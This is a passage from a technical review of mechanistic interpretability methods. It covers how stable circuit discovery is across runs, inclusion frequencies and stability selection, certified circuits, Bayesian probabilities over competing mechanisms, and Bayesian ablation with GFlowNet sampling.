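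Makou and colleagues found evidence for a core in the same family of models. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and the searches used words from different frequency bands, from rare to common. The circuits had different edges, but the edges shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, the shared edges recovered nearly all the accuracy in all five models.

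Makou and colleagues also checked whether their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the tests found differences in both function and structure in these models. This makes it less likely that the copying circuits appeared interchangeable only because the tests were insensitive.

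The two studies use "core" differently. Makou and colleagues' common edges appear in most conditions and are enough to do the task, but some passing circuits may lack some of them. Chen and colleagues look for edges that every passing circuit needs, and their removal tests rule out the three most promising candidates in GPT-2. A model can have the first kind of core without the second, and GPT-2 may be an example. The 11 edges common to all 20 sheaves exceed 90% accuracy on their own, but at least three of them are individually dispensable. Removing each of the other eight from the full model would show whether any of them could be essential.

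Niu is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent. They differ in the model, the task, the search method and the value given to excluded edges, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference in emphasis. Running the penalised search on the copying task would separate some of the possibilities. If it found accurate circuits without the common edges, that would show that the task doesn't require those edges and that ACDC tends to select them anyway.

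## What does it show when a component appears in most discovery runs?

A discovery method may keep selecting the same edges even when a model can do the task without them. Researchers who run a method several times still tend to trust the components that recur. They usually measure recurrence by inclusion frequency, the share of runs whose circuit contains a given component.

The meaning of a component's frequency depends on what changes between runs. Researchers may vary the sample of prompts, the random seed of the search, the kind of prompt, or their own settings, such as a pruning threshold. Recurrence across samples rules out a few unusual prompts as the reason a component was selected, and recurrence across settings rules out one particular threshold. In each case, the frequency describes how the method responds to that one change with everything else fixed.

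### A component in every run that the network can do without

In the earlier network with four components, a circuit passes if it contains a and at least one of b and c. A search that removes components one at a time and always tries removing b before c returns {a,c} every time.

| Component | Role in the passing circuits | Frequency, b tried before c | Frequency, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
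| a | In all of them | 100% | 100% |
| b | Interchangeable with c | 0% | 50% |
| c | Interchangeable with b | 100% | 50% |
| d | Never needed | 0% | 0% |

With the fixed order, a and c appear equally often, although a is necessary and c is not. So do b, which would work as well as c, and d, which does nothing. Running the search on new prompts doesn't help, because it returns {a,c} for those too. A random order solves the problem here because it lets the search reach both minimal circuits. But a real method may have biases that changing the random seed doesn't affect, such as a bias toward edges with large gradients.

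If every run returns a passing circuit, a component missing from any run cannot be in the core. But a component that appears in every run may still be outside the core, however many runs there are, because there may be passing circuits without it that the method never finds. If a component appears in all of 20 independent runs, we can be 95% confident only that the method omits it less than 14% of the time.

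Low frequencies are ambiguous too. If ten components could each do the job of b, testing components in a random order would give each a frequency of 10%. A useless component that the search kept by mistake in one run out of ten would have the same frequency.

### Stability selection and its error guarantee

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) introduced a standard way to use such frequencies to choose which of many variables belong in a statistical model. The procedure draws a random half of the data, runs an ordinary selection method on it, repeats this about 100 times, and keeps the variables selected in at least a threshold fraction of the runs.

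"Stability Selection" tests inclusion frequency, which is how often a variable is selected across random subsamples of the data, on vitamin production in 115 samples of a bacterium, with activity levels for 4,088 genes. The paper shuffles the values of all but six genes, so that the shuffled genes cannot be informative. The lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, selected 14 shuffled genes when tuned by cross-validation. When genes were ranked by inclusion frequency, the top four were all unshuffled. With some extra randomness in the lasso, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

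The procedure also comes with a bound on the expected number of false selections, $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1} \cdot \frac{q^2}{p},$$

where $\pi$ is the frequency threshold, which must exceed one half, $q$ is the average number of variables that the method selects, and $p$ is the number available. With a threshold of 90% and 1,000 variables, a method that selects 28 at a time should produce less than one false selection on average. If the bound applied to the roughly 32,500 edges of GPT-2 small, it would allow one false edge for circuits of about 161 edges, and about 33 for circuits of 930 edges.

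The bound has two main conditions besides independent samples. The base method must do at least as well as random guessing, a mild requirement. The irrelevant variables must also be exchangeable, meaning that the method treats them all alike. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may violate this condition, although the bound still held well in their numerical examples. Exchangeability is doubtful for the edges of a network, which differ in their layer, their type and the number of paths through them.

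The bound also assumes there is one true set of variables, so that anything outside it is a false selection. In the four-component network, {a,b} and {a,c} both pass, so whether c is a false selection depends on what the researcher is looking for. If the target is the core, then b, c and d are all false selections. The fixed-order search always selects c and never b or d, which violates exchangeability, so the bound doesn't apply.

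Faletto and Bien (2022) note in *Cluster Stability Selection* that a later version of stability selection, from *Variable selection with error control* (2011), treats the selection probabilities as the main quantities of interest. This version doesn't need a true set of variables, but its results describe the selection method and do not establish that any variable is necessary.

### Substitutes that split the vote

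Faletto and Bien studied variables that can stand in for each other. They simulated data in which a hidden variable strongly affected the outcome, and the analyst saw only ten noisy copies of it. Ten other variables had weaker effects, and 80 had none. Each copy predicted the outcome better than any of these 90 variables. But the lasso tends to select only one copy per run, so the selections were divided among the copies, and many of the weak variables were selected more often than individual copies were. Faletto and Bien proved that this splitting occurs in a simple case with two copies, and that stability selection can then miss both.

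Their remedy, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann had mentioned earlier, is to count how often the method selects at least one member of a group. In the four-component network, the group {b,c} has a frequency of 100% whichever order the search uses.

This requires knowing which components are substitutes. In regression, correlations between variables reveal which ones are. In circuit discovery, researchers could look for components that rarely appear together. When the order is random, b and c each appear in half of the runs but never in the same run, whereas two unrelated components with those frequencies would appear together in about a quarter of the runs.

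### How much circuits change with the prompts

Stability selection resamples data, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied the same idea to circuit discovery. They first measured the exact effect of patching each edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. Across prompts, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Discovery methods average such scores over prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages, so a small change in the data can move many borderline edges in or out of the circuit.

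They then studied EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks were indirect-object identification, subject-verb agreement and completing a date range. For the bootstrap test, they made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

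| Change between runs | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 56.1% | 44.0% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 79.0% | 30.0% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 79.9% | 15.0% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 56.1% share about 72% of their edges. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. With an average error of 44%, many of these circuits would fail any reasonable test of faithfulness. So although their instability is a problem for anyone who publishes such a circuit, it is only weak evidence that many good circuits exist.

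Comparing settings gives better evidence. On the date task, one choice of settings produced a 28-edge circuit for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and another produced a ten-edge circuit. The overlap figures imply that the two circuits shared only three edges, yet their errors were 19% and 20%. For indirect-object identification, two circuits shared a single edge, but both disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of the prompts. Their low overlap may only show that two methods can fail differently.

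Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap exceeds 80% over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They point out that instability can come from limited data or approximation error, so it does not prove that the task is unidentifiable. Stability does not prove that the task is identifiable either, since the search that always tries b before c has an overlap of 100%.

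### A more consistent edge score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced some of this variation by changing how the method scores edges. Suppose we move from the corrupted input to the clean one in $K$ equal steps. At step $k$, an activation on the edge has the value $a_k$, and the output's gradient with respect to it is $g_k$. EAP-IG and the new method, CEAP, give that activation the scores

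$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each one by how far the activation moves during that step. For example, an activation might rise from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and then to 1 in the second and last step, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG would give a score of 1 and CEAP would give 1.8. CEAP's score is more accurate because nearly all of the movement happens while the output is sensitive to it.

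Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their patching effects, while EAP-IG may not. They tested both methods on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, with four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful. A better score makes the selection less noisy, but it gives no information about passing circuits that the method does not select.

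CEAP did not remove the differences between prompt templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. An edge's frequency across such prompts therefore depends on the share of prompts from each group. If an edge is in every circuit from one group and none from the other, its frequency is 50% when half of the prompts come from the first group and 90% when nine tenths do.

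Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable. Training models to have sparse weights did not clearly help, because it increased the overlap between unrelated tasks as well as between templates. But the evidence for separate mechanisms is mostly structural, and circuits with different edges can be interchangeable. Running each group's circuits on the other group's prompts would be a more direct test.

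### Rare edges that improve performance

Makou and colleagues ran that kind of test on their copying circuits, which they extracted three times for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the edges recurred in all three extractions for the same condition. A circuit's accuracy on the test data from another extraction was on average within 2% of its accuracy on its own data.

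Adding the edges that appeared in only one of the five conditions to the edges common to all five raised accuracy by 12 points in the smallest model and 76 in the largest. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 to 3 points. The improvement extended to the other conditions, which gained 81 to 97% as much as the one in which the edges had appeared. Yet these edges looked like noise when tested by themselves, because they scored 0% as a circuit and only 1 to 2% of them recurred in all three extractions.

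The edges present in all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of that accuracy in the larger models, and adding the rare edges to that set made almost no difference. Many of the rare edges therefore seem to be substitutes that matter when more common edges are missing.

Arithmetic may explain why the majority set, the edges that appear in more than half of the circuits, works where the intersection fails. Suppose each of five circuits contains exactly one of two interchangeable edges. If both edges appear at least once, the intersection contains neither, but the majority set contains the one that appears in at least three circuits. With three interchangeable edges, the counts could be two, two and one, and the majority set would contain none of them. A majority set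 can therefore fail the task, so researchers need to test it as a circuit before they report it.

Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions for each condition, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, or roughly ten hours each.

### CIRCUS and the analyst's settings

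Repeated pruning takes much less compute than repeated discovery. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) adapted stability selection to measure how much a circuit depends on the analyst's thresholds. The method starts from a single attribution graph, which shows how a model's internal features affect each other and the output on one prompt. A transcoder, which is a separately trained network, extracts these features from the model's activations. The full graph is too large to read, so analysts prune it with one threshold for nodes and another for edges. Each threshold sets the share of the total influence to keep.

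CIRCUS prunes the same graph under $B$ different settings and gives each edge the score

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep } e}{B}.$$

Edges with a score of 1 are core edges, and together they form the consensus circuit. "Core" here refers only to the chosen settings, not to all passing circuits. Edges with scores of at least 0.5 but below 1 are contingent, and edges below 0.5 are noise. The procedure adds about 0.2 seconds to the time needed to build the graph.

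The choice of settings can make the consensus trivial. Suppose the node and edge thresholds are 0.6 and 0.95 in the strictest setting, 0.8 and 0.98 in the next, and 0.9 and 0.99 in the loosest. Each setting keeps everything that the stricter ones keep, so the edges common to all three are simply the strictest circuit. (Parekh's discussion of the results calls it the loosest, but the formal definition shows that it is the strictest.)

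Parekh's solution is to cross the thresholds. A setting of 0.6 and 0.99 keeps few nodes but many edges, while 0.9 and 0.95 does the opposite, so neither circuit contains the other. This may only partly solve the problem. If the two thresholds acted independently, an edge would survive both settings exactly when it survived 0.6 and 0.95, and the consensus would again equal the circuit from one strict setting. Crossing the thresholds gives a different consensus only if removing nodes changes which of the remaining edges pass.

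Parekh tested Gemma-2-2B on 50 short factual prompts and Llama-3.2-1B on 20. Influence retained is the share of the graph's total edge weight that a circuit keeps. Each baseline has as many edges as the consensus, and these are either the most influential edges in the union of all the pruned circuits or a random sample from that union.

| Model | Settings | Influence retained | Beat most influential edges | Beat random edges | Same as a single setting |
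|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3 nested | 81.7% | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemma | 5 crossed | 82.2% | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Gemma | 9 crossed | 80.8% | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Llama | 3 nested | 88.6% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama | 5 crossed | 88.3% | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama | 9 crossed | 89.2% | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With five crossed settings on Gemma, the consensus beat the most influential edges on only 30 of 50 prompts and beat random edges on only 20. The results with nine settings are much better, but they are weak evidence for combining settings, because the nested consensus, which is just the circuit from one strict setting, did at least as well on both comparisons in both models.

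The best single setting for each prompt also beat the consensus, on 44 of 50 prompts for Gemma and 14 of 20 for Llama. Parekh replies that an analyst would not know in advance which setting was best. But if the comparison used influence retained, the analyst could find the best setting by calculating that measure from the graph. In any case, the consensus and the best setting differed in influence retained by at most two percentage points on every prompt.

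Influence retained measures weight in a graph, not an effect on the model, so Parekh also ran a patching experiment on 20 prompts. Copying the consensus nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer moved the model's output towards that answer by an average of 19.4 points, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched for influence. The consensus nodes clearly affect the output, but patching every node in the union moved it by 34.2 points, so the consensus nodes produced only 57% of the union's effect.

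These figures are a reason to be cautious about the label "noise". In a smaller analysis with three settings, 73% of the edges in the union had scores below 0.5. The rank correlation between an edge's score and the estimated effect of ablating it was only 0.29. An edge with several substitutes could have a low score and still belong to a working circuit.

The score also depends on which settings the analyst includes. If two of four settings keep an edge, its score is 0.5. Adding four settings that closely resemble the two that keep the edge would raise the score to 0.75 without any new information about the network. Unlike prompts, which are sampled from a population, settings have no natural population that determines how often each should count. Parekh compares the scores to posterior inclusion probabilities but notes that they lack the formal guarantees that those probabilities and stability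 selection have.

### Circuits with a certificate of stability

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) varied the data again and proved a limit on how much edits to the dataset can change an inclusion frequency. Their method deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs any discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the share of runs that include it is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and rejects it if the share of runs without it is reliably above $\tau$. Otherwise it abstains, which also leaves the component out.

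In the experiments on image classifiers, the deletion probability was 60% and the threshold 95%. Suppose someone replaces one image. About 60% of the runs would have deleted that image anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40% of them. A component with a true frequency above 95% therefore stays above 55% and keeps its majority. With deletion probability $p$, a change to $r$ examples can affect at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the runs, so the majority is safe for up to

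$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions. This gives one edit for the image experiments and between eight and 59 for those on GPT-2 small. Anani and colleagues present the result as a guarantee that the decision stays the same. Strictly, the proof shows that the component keeps its majority, not that it would pass the 95% threshold again on the edited data.

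The guarantee for 59 edits is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers that many only by making each run depend on very little of the data. It requires deleting each prompt with a probability of 99%, and the GPT-2 datasets had 100 prompts. Runs therefore used one prompt on average, and about 37% would have had none unless the program redrew empty samples.

Certification cannot show that a component is necessary. An algorithm that returned the same 100 edges whatever the data would have all of them certified. When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds on 100 image classes, the circuits overlapped by 97.3% on average, and by more than 95% even for the ten least stable classes. Each repetition used the same images and averaged over 1,000 deletions, so this result mainly shows that 1,000 deletions are enough to estimate the frequencies.

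The certified circuits were often smaller than the ordinary ones. For indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, certification reduced the best circuit from 30% of the edges to 12.9%, and both versions had perfect accuracy. This supports Anani and colleagues' view that many of the unstable edges were unnecessary.

Their results on images are harder to interpret. On a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Each circuit was specific to one class and was tested only on images of that class, so a circuit biased towards its own class would score well. Such a circuit may be good at detecting its class, but it does not reproduce the network's behaviour on those photographs.

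### Testing necessity directly

Inclusion frequencies are most useful for deciding what to test next. Researchers can apply the core test to a component that appears in every run. If the result is inconclusive because the test is not monotone, they can prohibit the component and search again. Prohibiting several components at once saves time, since finding one passing circuit without ten of them rules all ten out of the core.

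A component that appears in few runs may have backups, like b in the four-component network, so researchers need to ablate it together with its likely substitutes before they call it irrelevant.

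## How can probabilities be assigned to competing mechanisms?

An inclusion frequency of 90% does not mean that a component has a 90% chance of belonging to the mechanism. Researchers who want a probability of that kind need Bayes' theorem, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes as one way to report explanations that the evidence cannot separate. For a hypothesis $h$ about the mechanism and test results $D$,

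$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, $P(D \mid h)$ is the likelihood and $P(h \mid D)$ is the posterior. A 95% credible set is a group of hypotheses, usually the smallest, whose posterior probabilities add up to at least 95%. The sum in the formula covers only the hypotheses the researcher has listed, so the posterior probabilities add up to one even if every hypothesis on the list is wrong.

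### Likelihoods for a deterministic network

Scientists usually need a likelihood because their measurements are noisy. A trained network under fixed settings always gives the same output for the same input, and researchers can read every activation exactly. If a hypothesis makes a definite prediction for each test, its likelihood is 1 when all the predictions are right and 0 otherwise. Bayes' theorem then removes the refuted hypotheses and rescales the other probabilities to add up to one, and repeating a test doesn't change them.

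Nobody can run every test, so two hypotheses that agree on the inputs and interventions tried so far may disagree on others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) handles the resulting uncertainty without priors. It defines an explanation's fidelity as its average score over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, then puts statistical bounds on that average. The bounds indicate how well one explanation fits, but they don't give its probability relative to rival explanations.

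Most mechanistic hypotheses are also only approximately right. A circuit that reproduces 95% of a model's answers is wrong about the other 5%, so allowing only likelihoods of 0 and 1 would eliminate it. Researchers can avoid this by treating each prediction as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in a puzzle where an agent identifies three hidden logic circuits by asking questions with binary answers. The puzzle has between 252 and 3,924 distinguishable solutions, depending on the available gates. All the solutions that fit the answers so far receive the same update, so they stay equally probable. After 18 questions, the computed probabilities differed from the exact posterior by a total of 0.027, because that much probability remained on solutions that the answers had refuted.

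In a real network, $\varepsilon$ reflects how crude the hypothesis is, not randomness in the network. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its method, which uses a sparse linear formula to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. The equation has the error term of an ordinary statistical model, but the paper interprets it as the error of the linear approximation because the activations are deterministic.

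Unlike noise, approximation error does not average out as data accumulate. Suppose one circuit matches the full model on 9,500 of 10,000 prompts and another on 9,490. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each extra match multiplies the odds by 99, so ten extra matches favour the first circuit by about $9 \times 10^{19}$ to 1. The posterior therefore puts almost all its probability on the first circuit, even though that circuit fails to match the full model on 500 prompts.

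A posterior over a network's weights describes uncertainty about which network the data support, not about which mechanism a given network uses. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) samples weights that would fit the training data about equally well and finds that the resulting networks can have markedly different explanations. A researcher who studies one finished network doesn't have this uncertainty, because its weights are known exactly.

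### Tests that leave the odds unchanged

Dividing Bayes' theorem for one hypothesis by the same formula for another cancels the sum and gives

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

Statisticians call the ratio of likelihoods the Bayes factor. If two hypotheses predict the same result for every test in $D$, the Bayes factor is 1, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. This holds for any number of tests and any value of $\varepsilon$.

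Suppose a researcher thinks that a network might run one of the two XOR programs described earlier, or might compute OR. The researcher assigns a prior of 48% to the program that checks for "at least one, not both", 32% to the one that checks for "one without the other", and 20% to OR. The priors of the two XOR programs are therefore in the ratio 60 to 40. The network in fact computes XOR.

| Evidence | "At least one, not both" | "One without the other" | OR |
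|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| The three input pairs with at least one false input | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| All four input pairs | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The pair (true, true) eliminates OR, and the other two hypotheses share its 20% in proportion to their priors. Both become more probable, but the evidence does not favour one over the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, OR would keep a probability of about 0.25%, and the ratio between the other two would still be 60 to 40.

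A reader who sees only the posterior could mistake an effect of the prior for a finding. If the first two hypotheses had started in the ratio 96 to 4, the 95% credible set would contain only the first, even though no test had distinguished them. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the total probability of each group of indistinguishable hypotheses and stating that the odds within each group come from the prior.

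An intervention can change the probabilities. Suppose the first two hypotheses both place their first check in the same hidden unit. The experimenter runs the network on (false, false) but gives that unit the activation it has on (false, true). The output should change to true if the unit represents "at least one is true", and stay false if it represents "the first without the second". If the output stays false, then with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the probability of the second hypothesis rises from 40% to 98.5%.

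Researchers can use the current probabilities to pick such a test. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* scores each possible question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer would reduce uncertainty on average. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits. The swap would remove 0.89 bits on average, and another run on any of the four input pairs would remove none.

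### Simple hypotheses and duplicate hypotheses

When tests cannot separate two explanations, their relative probability depends on the prior, so researchers need to justify it. One common prior favours simple explanations. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) assesses explanations by their faithfulness and complexity, using the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the hypothesis that allows the shortest total description. A penalty on length is equivalent to a prior in which each extra bit halves the probability. An explanation ten bits shorter than its rival therefore starts with odds of 1,024 to 1, and those odds stay the same if the tests cannot separate the two.

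Giving every hypothesis the same prior makes the result depend on how the researcher divides up the possibilities, so it is less neutral than it may seem. Suppose the researcher has written down nine slightly different circuits for one mechanism and one circuit for its rival. With equal priors for the ten circuits, the first mechanism has a probability of 90% before any test. Adding another 90 variants of it raises this to 99%. If all the circuits pass the tests, the posterior will also be 99%.

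This could easily happen with real explanations. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied, perfect circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. If every complete explanation gets the same prior, a circuit with 1,000 interpretations starts out ten times as probable as one with 100, although the number of ways to label a circuit is not evidence that the network relies on it.

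Merging hypotheses that make identical predictions removes exact duplicates. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* does this before assigning probabilities. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) also discards such duplicates when it approximates a network's predictions with a weighted mixture of readable hypotheses. But two versions of one mechanism that differ on a single rare prompt would both remain. To handle these near-duplicates, the researcher can give each mechanism a prior and then divide that prior among the mechanism's versions. In the example, each mechanism would get 50%, and each of the nine circuits for the first would get about 5.6%. This requires judging which circuits are versions of the same mechanism, which is often what the researcher hoped to learn.

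It therefore makes sense to repeat the calculation with other priors. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) uses existing knowledge as a prior when learning networks of statistical dependence, and corrupts that knowledge to see how much the results change. Its prior has finite strength, so enough contrary data can overrule it, unless the competing hypotheses make the same predictions.

### A distribution over masks of 24 units

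In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) calculated a complete distribution over the ways to ablate one layer of a small network. The network models human knowledge of animals. It takes an animal and a task as inputs and predicts the animal's features that are relevant to the task. Given an elephant and the task "category", for example, it should predict "is an animal". The data cover 350 animals, 2,896 features and 36 tasks.

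A layer of 24 units represents the task. A mask either leaves each unit on or sets it to zero, so there are $2^{24}$ masks, or about 16.8 million. Nam and colleagues measured the network's performance on every task under every mask. Most features don't apply to most animals, so a network that always answered "no" would have a high ordinary accuracy. Nam and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean of the accuracy on features that apply and the accuracy on features that don't, which gives such a network a score of zero.

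They then asked which mask was probably in place, given that the network had succeeded. If $p(m,t)$ is the performance on task $t$ under mask $m$, $c$ stands for a correct answer, and every mask has the same prior, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(m \mid t, c) = \frac{p(m,t)}{\sum_{m'} p(m',t)}.$$

Nam and colleagues found this distribution too flat to be useful. A mask with a performance of 95% is only 1.9 times as probable as one with 50%. They replaced performance with odds:

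$$P(m \mid t, c) = \frac{p(m,t)\,/\,(1-p(m,t))}{\sum_{m'} p(m',t)\,/\,(1-p(m',t))}.$$

A performance of 95% gives odds of 19 and a performance of 50% gives odds of 1, so the first mask is now 19 times as probable as the second. A performance of exactly 100% would give infinite odds, so they adjusted both accuracies by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

### Unit importance and entropy

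The distribution gives each unit $i$ a probability $\pi_i$ of being on when the network succeeds. The uncertainty about the unit's state is its entropy,

$$H_i = -\pi_i \log_2 \pi_i - (1-\pi_i)\log_2(1-\pi_i),$$

which is 1 bit when $\pi_i$ is 50% and 0 when it is 0% or 100%. Nam and colleagues define the unit's importance as $1 - H_i$. A unit that the task requires has an importance near 1, and so does a unit that interferes with the task, because the network succeeds only when that unit is off. An irrelevant unit has an importance near 0.

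The units' importance correlated with their activations at 0.66, but many strongly active units had low importance, so a researcher who looked only at activations would have overrated them. The importances also reflected the order in which the network began to learn the tasks. The units' total entropy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with that order, compared with 0.57 for total activation. This fits Nam and colleagues' prediction that tasks learned earlier would depend on more units.

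A list of importances leaves out how the units work together. To measure this, Nam and colleagues compared the entropy of the whole mask, $H(m)$, with the sum of the entropies of the units:

$$\Delta H = 1 - \frac{H(m)}{\sum_i H_i}.$$

If the units are independent, the component entropies add up to the entropy of the whole circuit and $\Delta H$ is zero. In the earlier network with four components, where a circuit passes if it contains a and at least one of b and c, we can give the six passing circuits equal probability. Component a is in all of them, b and c are each in four, and d is in three. The importances are 1 for a, 0.08 for b and c, and 0 for d. The component entropies add up to 2.84 bits, the entropy of the whole circuit is 2.58 bits, and $\Delta H$ is 8.9%. Components b and c therefore score barely higher than the useless d, although no circuit passes without at least one of them.

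The average $\Delta H$ in Nam and colleagues' network was 4.62%, which they interpret as a sign that its task representations are mostly modular, with little dependence between units. They may be right, but a low average doesn't rule out components that back each other up. With 20 more irrelevant components, the four-component network would have a $\Delta H$ of only 1.1%, but b and c would still be perfect substitutes.

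They also reversed the inference to measure how much a mask reveals about the task. Knowing that one particular unit was on reduced the uncertainty about the task by about 4.21%, while knowing the whole mask reduced it by an average of 82.6%. With 36 equally probable tasks, the initial uncertainty is 5.17 bits, so knowing the whole mask leaves about 0.9 bits on average, slightly less than the uncertainty between two equally probable tasks.

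Nam and colleagues conclude that single units carry little information about the task and that the network relies on combinations of them. The figure for whole masks is evidence that combinations matter. The figure for single units is weaker evidence, because the measure gives a low score even to a specialised unit. Suppose a unit is required for one task and irrelevant to the other 35. The unit is then on in every success at the first task and in half of the successes at each of the others. Knowing that it is on makes the first task only twice as probable as any other, which reduces the uncertainty about the task by about 0.3%.

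### Whether the odds still give a posterior

The version with odds is not the posterior for Nam and colleagues' original prior and likelihood. Since the odds equal $p$ multiplied by $1/(1-p)$, they would give a posterior only if the prior probability of each mask had been proportional to $1/(1-p)$. A researcher could not have held that prior before running the tests, because it depends on the results. Even the version without odds is only loosely Bayesian, since a geometric mean of two accuracies is not the probability of an event.

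Nam and colleagues preferred the odds to plain performance because the results agreed better with other measures. For example, they compared tasks in two ways, by the distance between mask distributions and by the similarity of activations. The correlation between the two was 0.66 with plain performance and 0.89 with odds. This is a reasonable way to choose a descriptive score, but agreement with activations does not show that the probabilities are right. It is also a slightly awkward criterion, because the method is supposed to improve on activations.

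A third version treats each of the network's 1,013,600 predictions (350 animals times 2,896 features) as an independent trial. It was rejected because almost all the probability falls on a few nearly perfect masks. If success means getting every prediction right, a mask with 99% accuracy is about $10^{445}$ times as probable as one with 98.9%. The same measurements can therefore produce a nearly flat distribution or one concentrated on a few masks, depending on how the researcher converts performance into a likelihood.

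The probabilities in Nam and colleagues' formula describe uncertainty about which mask an imagined experimenter picked at random, given only that the network succeeded. They don't describe uncertainty about how the network works, because Nam and colleagues had already measured the effect of every mask. Two masks can both work perfectly, so a probability of one in a million does not mean that a mask is probably wrong. The distribution is similar to a set of passing masks, except that it gives better masks more weight instead of applying a cut-off.

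When a distribution over masks is read as a distribution over mechanisms, an equal prior on masks favors mechanisms with few parts. With 24 units, $2^{22}$ masks preserve a mechanism that needs only two particular units, while $2^{19}$ preserve one that needs five. If all these masks perform equally well, the first group has eight times the total weight of the second. Near-duplicates inflate a mechanism's probability in the same way.

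### Sampling masks with a GFlowNet

Evaluating every mask on all 36 tasks took nearly 100 hours of GPU time, and each additional unit would double the number of masks. Nam and colleagues therefore trained a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to draw masks with probabilities proportional to their odds. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) explains that a GFlowNet is meant to sample every option in proportion to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that maximise the reward. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced the method and reported that it found more than 500 distinct groups of high-scoring molecules, compared with fewer than 100 for an established method.

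The sampler starts with every unit on. At each step it either switches one unit off or stops and returns the current mask. Suppose there are two units, and the mask scores 4 with both on, 3 with only the first on, 2 with only the second on and 1 with neither on. The scores add up to 10, so the sampler should return these masks 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. It can do so with the following probabilities.

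| Current mask | Stop | Switch off the first unit | Switch off the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Only the first on | 6 in 7 | 1 in 7 | – |
| Only the second on | 4 in 5 | – | 1 in 5 |
| Neither on | 100% | – | – |

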